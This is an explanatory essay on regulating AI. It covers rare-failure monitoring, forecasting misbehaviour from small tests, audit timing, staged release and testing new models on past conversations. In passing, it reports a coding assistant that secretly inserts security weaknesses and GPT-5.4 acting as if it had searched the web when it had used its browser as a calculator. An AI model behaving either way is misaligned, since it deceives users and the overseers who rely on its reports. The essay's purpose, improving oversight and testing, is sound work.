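Monitoring works much less well if nobody notices the failure. Suppose a coding assistant with the same failure rate and number of uses sometimes adds a hidden security weakness to a program. Reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations a day would come across one such case every 100 days on average, and they would still have to recognise it. About 1,000 cases would occur in that time.

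A monitor might detect a catastrophic failure the first time it happens, but that is too late to prevent that first catastrophe. Pre-release tests can miss such a failure if it is rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. In a system with a million conversations a day, it would happen about once every ten days.

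Testers can find rare failures more easily if they know where to look. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about dangerous chemistry, and a model gives harmful help in one out of 100 of those. Its overall failure rate is again one in 100,000, but 300 prompts about dangerous chemistry would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for severe harms that people can foresee. Unforeseen harms can often be discovered only once the model is in use.

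Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to estimate rare failures from small tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some requests are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. If p₁ is the chance of harm from the first request, p₂ from the second, and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

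1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A request with a 1% chance of producing harm will usually look safe if a tester tries it once. The researchers instead estimate each request's probability of harm, p, convert it into the score −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores. These scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the researchers extend the line to estimate how likely the most dangerous request in a much larger set is to produce harm.

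In one study, 86% of the misuse forecasts made from 900 requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk among 90,000. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a model needs more work, but too imprecise for a legal limit. They also rely on the test requests coming from the same source as the real ones, so they could miss a new kind of attack.

### Checking the company's decision later

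A regulator can also set a rule for the period before release but check compliance only if something goes wrong. Gillis and colleagues analyse this option by dividing a system's life into three stages: before training, between training and use, and during use. A rule can ban certain training data at the first stage, require the finished model to pass a stress test at the second, or limit harm in practice at the third.

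In the paper's main example, a lender chooses between a risky rule that gives credit to many people and a conservative one that accepts only safe borrowers. The regulator values the risky rule at 5 in good economic conditions and −1 in bad ones, and the conservative rule at 2 in both. The lender always earns more from the risky rule.

Before choosing, the lender sees some data. The data are promising three times out of four, and conditions then turn out well with a probability of two-thirds. Otherwise, the data show that conditions will be bad. The regulator wants the lender to use the risky rule after promising data, when it is worth 3 on average, and the conservative rule, worth 2, otherwise. This policy is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75 on average.

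The table compares five ways to regulate the lender, where c is the cost of examining its model and data. In the last column, c is set to 1.

| Approach | Lender's average profit | Value to the regulator | Value if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ban the risky rule | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Severe penalty for every bad outcome | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Audit before use | 3.75 | 2.75 − c | 1.75 |
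| Audit only after a bad outcome | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 | 2.5 |

If c is 1, auditing every model before use is worse than not regulating at all. Auditing only after a bad outcome is the best option, because the regulator pays for an audit only a quarter of the time. The lender still follows the rule, since an audit that finds a breach would reduce its profit to −6. A severe penalty for every bad outcome works less well because it also punishes the lender for bad luck, so the lender becomes too cautious.

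This result depends on the regulator noticing the bad outcome. Suppose it notices only one in ten. A lender that knows conditions will be bad would then average 1.2 from the risky rule, earning 2 nine times out of ten and losing 6 otherwise. The conservative rule would earn it only 1, so the threat would not deter it. With these payoffs, the threat works only if the regulator notices at least one bad outcome in eight. The regulator might easily notice fewer than that when a hiring tool is biased, because rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected.

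Gillis and colleagues conclude that regulators should check systems before use if conditions in use are hard to predict and penalties are limited. Checking outcomes may be enough when the training data closely resemble actual use and penalties are effective. Their model leaves out which companies to audit and how often. It is still a useful answer to Castro's objection about delay, because a regulator can require a test before release without making every company wait for a review.

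### Releasing a system in stages

Regulators can also combine the two by letting a few people use a system first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a two-stage policy gives the best result for society in their economic model. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide between public release and withdrawal. A tax on expected harm doesn't do as well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

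*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) proposes a cap on how fast a technology can grow. Society learns about a technology partly by using it more widely, which could irreversibly spread something dangerous, and partly by waiting, which delays the benefits. An adaptive cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants.

Suppose the assistant that sometimes charges customers twice first handles 1% of its eventual traffic, or 10,000 conversations a day. Over 30 days, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one double charge. The company would expect about three, compared with 300 over the same period after a full release. The trial would cost the company most of a month's revenue, which is Ball's objection, though a regulator could shorten the trial for products with only minor risks.

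The first users also need to resemble the later ones. The companies with early access to Mythos included Amazon and Google, whose experts are good at finding security flaws but probably don't use a model as a lonely teenager would. Sexton also wants defenders of critical infrastructure to receive powerful models first, and the Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered approach in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. A developer could offer a model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. That would reveal some faults, but it wouldn't show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

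The evidence for staged release is mostly theoretical. Guerreiro et al. and *Technology Speed Limits* show that it can be the best policy under their assumptions, but do not show that it has reduced harm from AI. The Mythos release is a real example, but nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

Data from a system in use can also improve the tests for its successor. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and cut each one off after a user message. They then had an unreleased model write the next reply, measured how often it misbehaved, and compared that rate with the rate in real conversations after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

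The method was good at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it, where they could, with OpenAI's existing tests, which used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In these comparisons, for types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right 92% of the time and the existing tests were right 54% of the time.

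Some proposals would turn every incident into a new test question. Such questions are useful for checking whether the developer has fixed a known fault. But past failures are not a good sample of what users normally ask, so they are a poor guide to how often the next model will fail. A regulator could ask for tests based on past incidents as well as tests based on normal use.

The simulated conversations were also harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

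The method badly underestimated one behaviour, in which GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, their estimates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

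This study is the best evidence that combining the two kinds of check can work, though it shows that doing so improves forecasts, not that it reduces harm. OpenAI tested its own models on private data, so a regulator would want someone independent to repeat the study. The researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. Outside auditors could therefore use public data in a similar way, but their predictions would be less accurate.

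### Triggers and expiry dates

A regulator could also require new tests after certain events. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which is about models that companies use internally, suggests triggers such as new dangerous abilities, integration into a high-stakes application, and a pattern of worrying incidents. The EU AI Act's trigger is a "substantial modification", but TRENDS Research objects that the term is unclear and that providers decide for themselves what it covers. A numerical threshold would be harder to dispute. For example, the provider of a tax assistant might have to retest it if the share of questions from self-employed people rose from 10% to more than 20%.

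The FDA's change control plans for medical devices already apply this idea, but they cover only changes the manufacturer makes. Regulators could collect incident reports themselves to learn about other problems. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends the systems that American and European drug regulators use to record side effects. If three hospitals each reported one strange error by the same AI tool, a regulator with all three reports could order a new test, even though each hospital alone might dismiss its error as bad luck. Regulators would have difficulty finding a few serious reports among many trivial ones.

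Approvals could also expire. Sexton wants any decision to release or block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible, and Lee and colleagues suggested something similar for medical devices. When an approval expires, the company has to provide evidence that the product still works, whereas with a permanent approval the regulator has to find evidence of harm before it can act.

New York's yearly bias audits are a partial test of giving approvals an expiry date, and researchers could find no follow-up for about half of the early audits. An expiry date probably won't achieve much unless someone checks which approvals have lapsed, and it can't remove downloaded weights from people's computers.

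Congress is considering a different combination in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Private auditors licensed by the government would examine developers' safety claims and procedures. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that Congress should make risk assessment mandatory before and after release, including for open models.

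In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a supervisor could examine how a company tests, releases and monitors all its models, much as a bank supervisor examines more than one loan. It would still have to act before release when a company publishes a model's weights. According to Lawfare, Ball has also proposed a voluntary system in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models before release.
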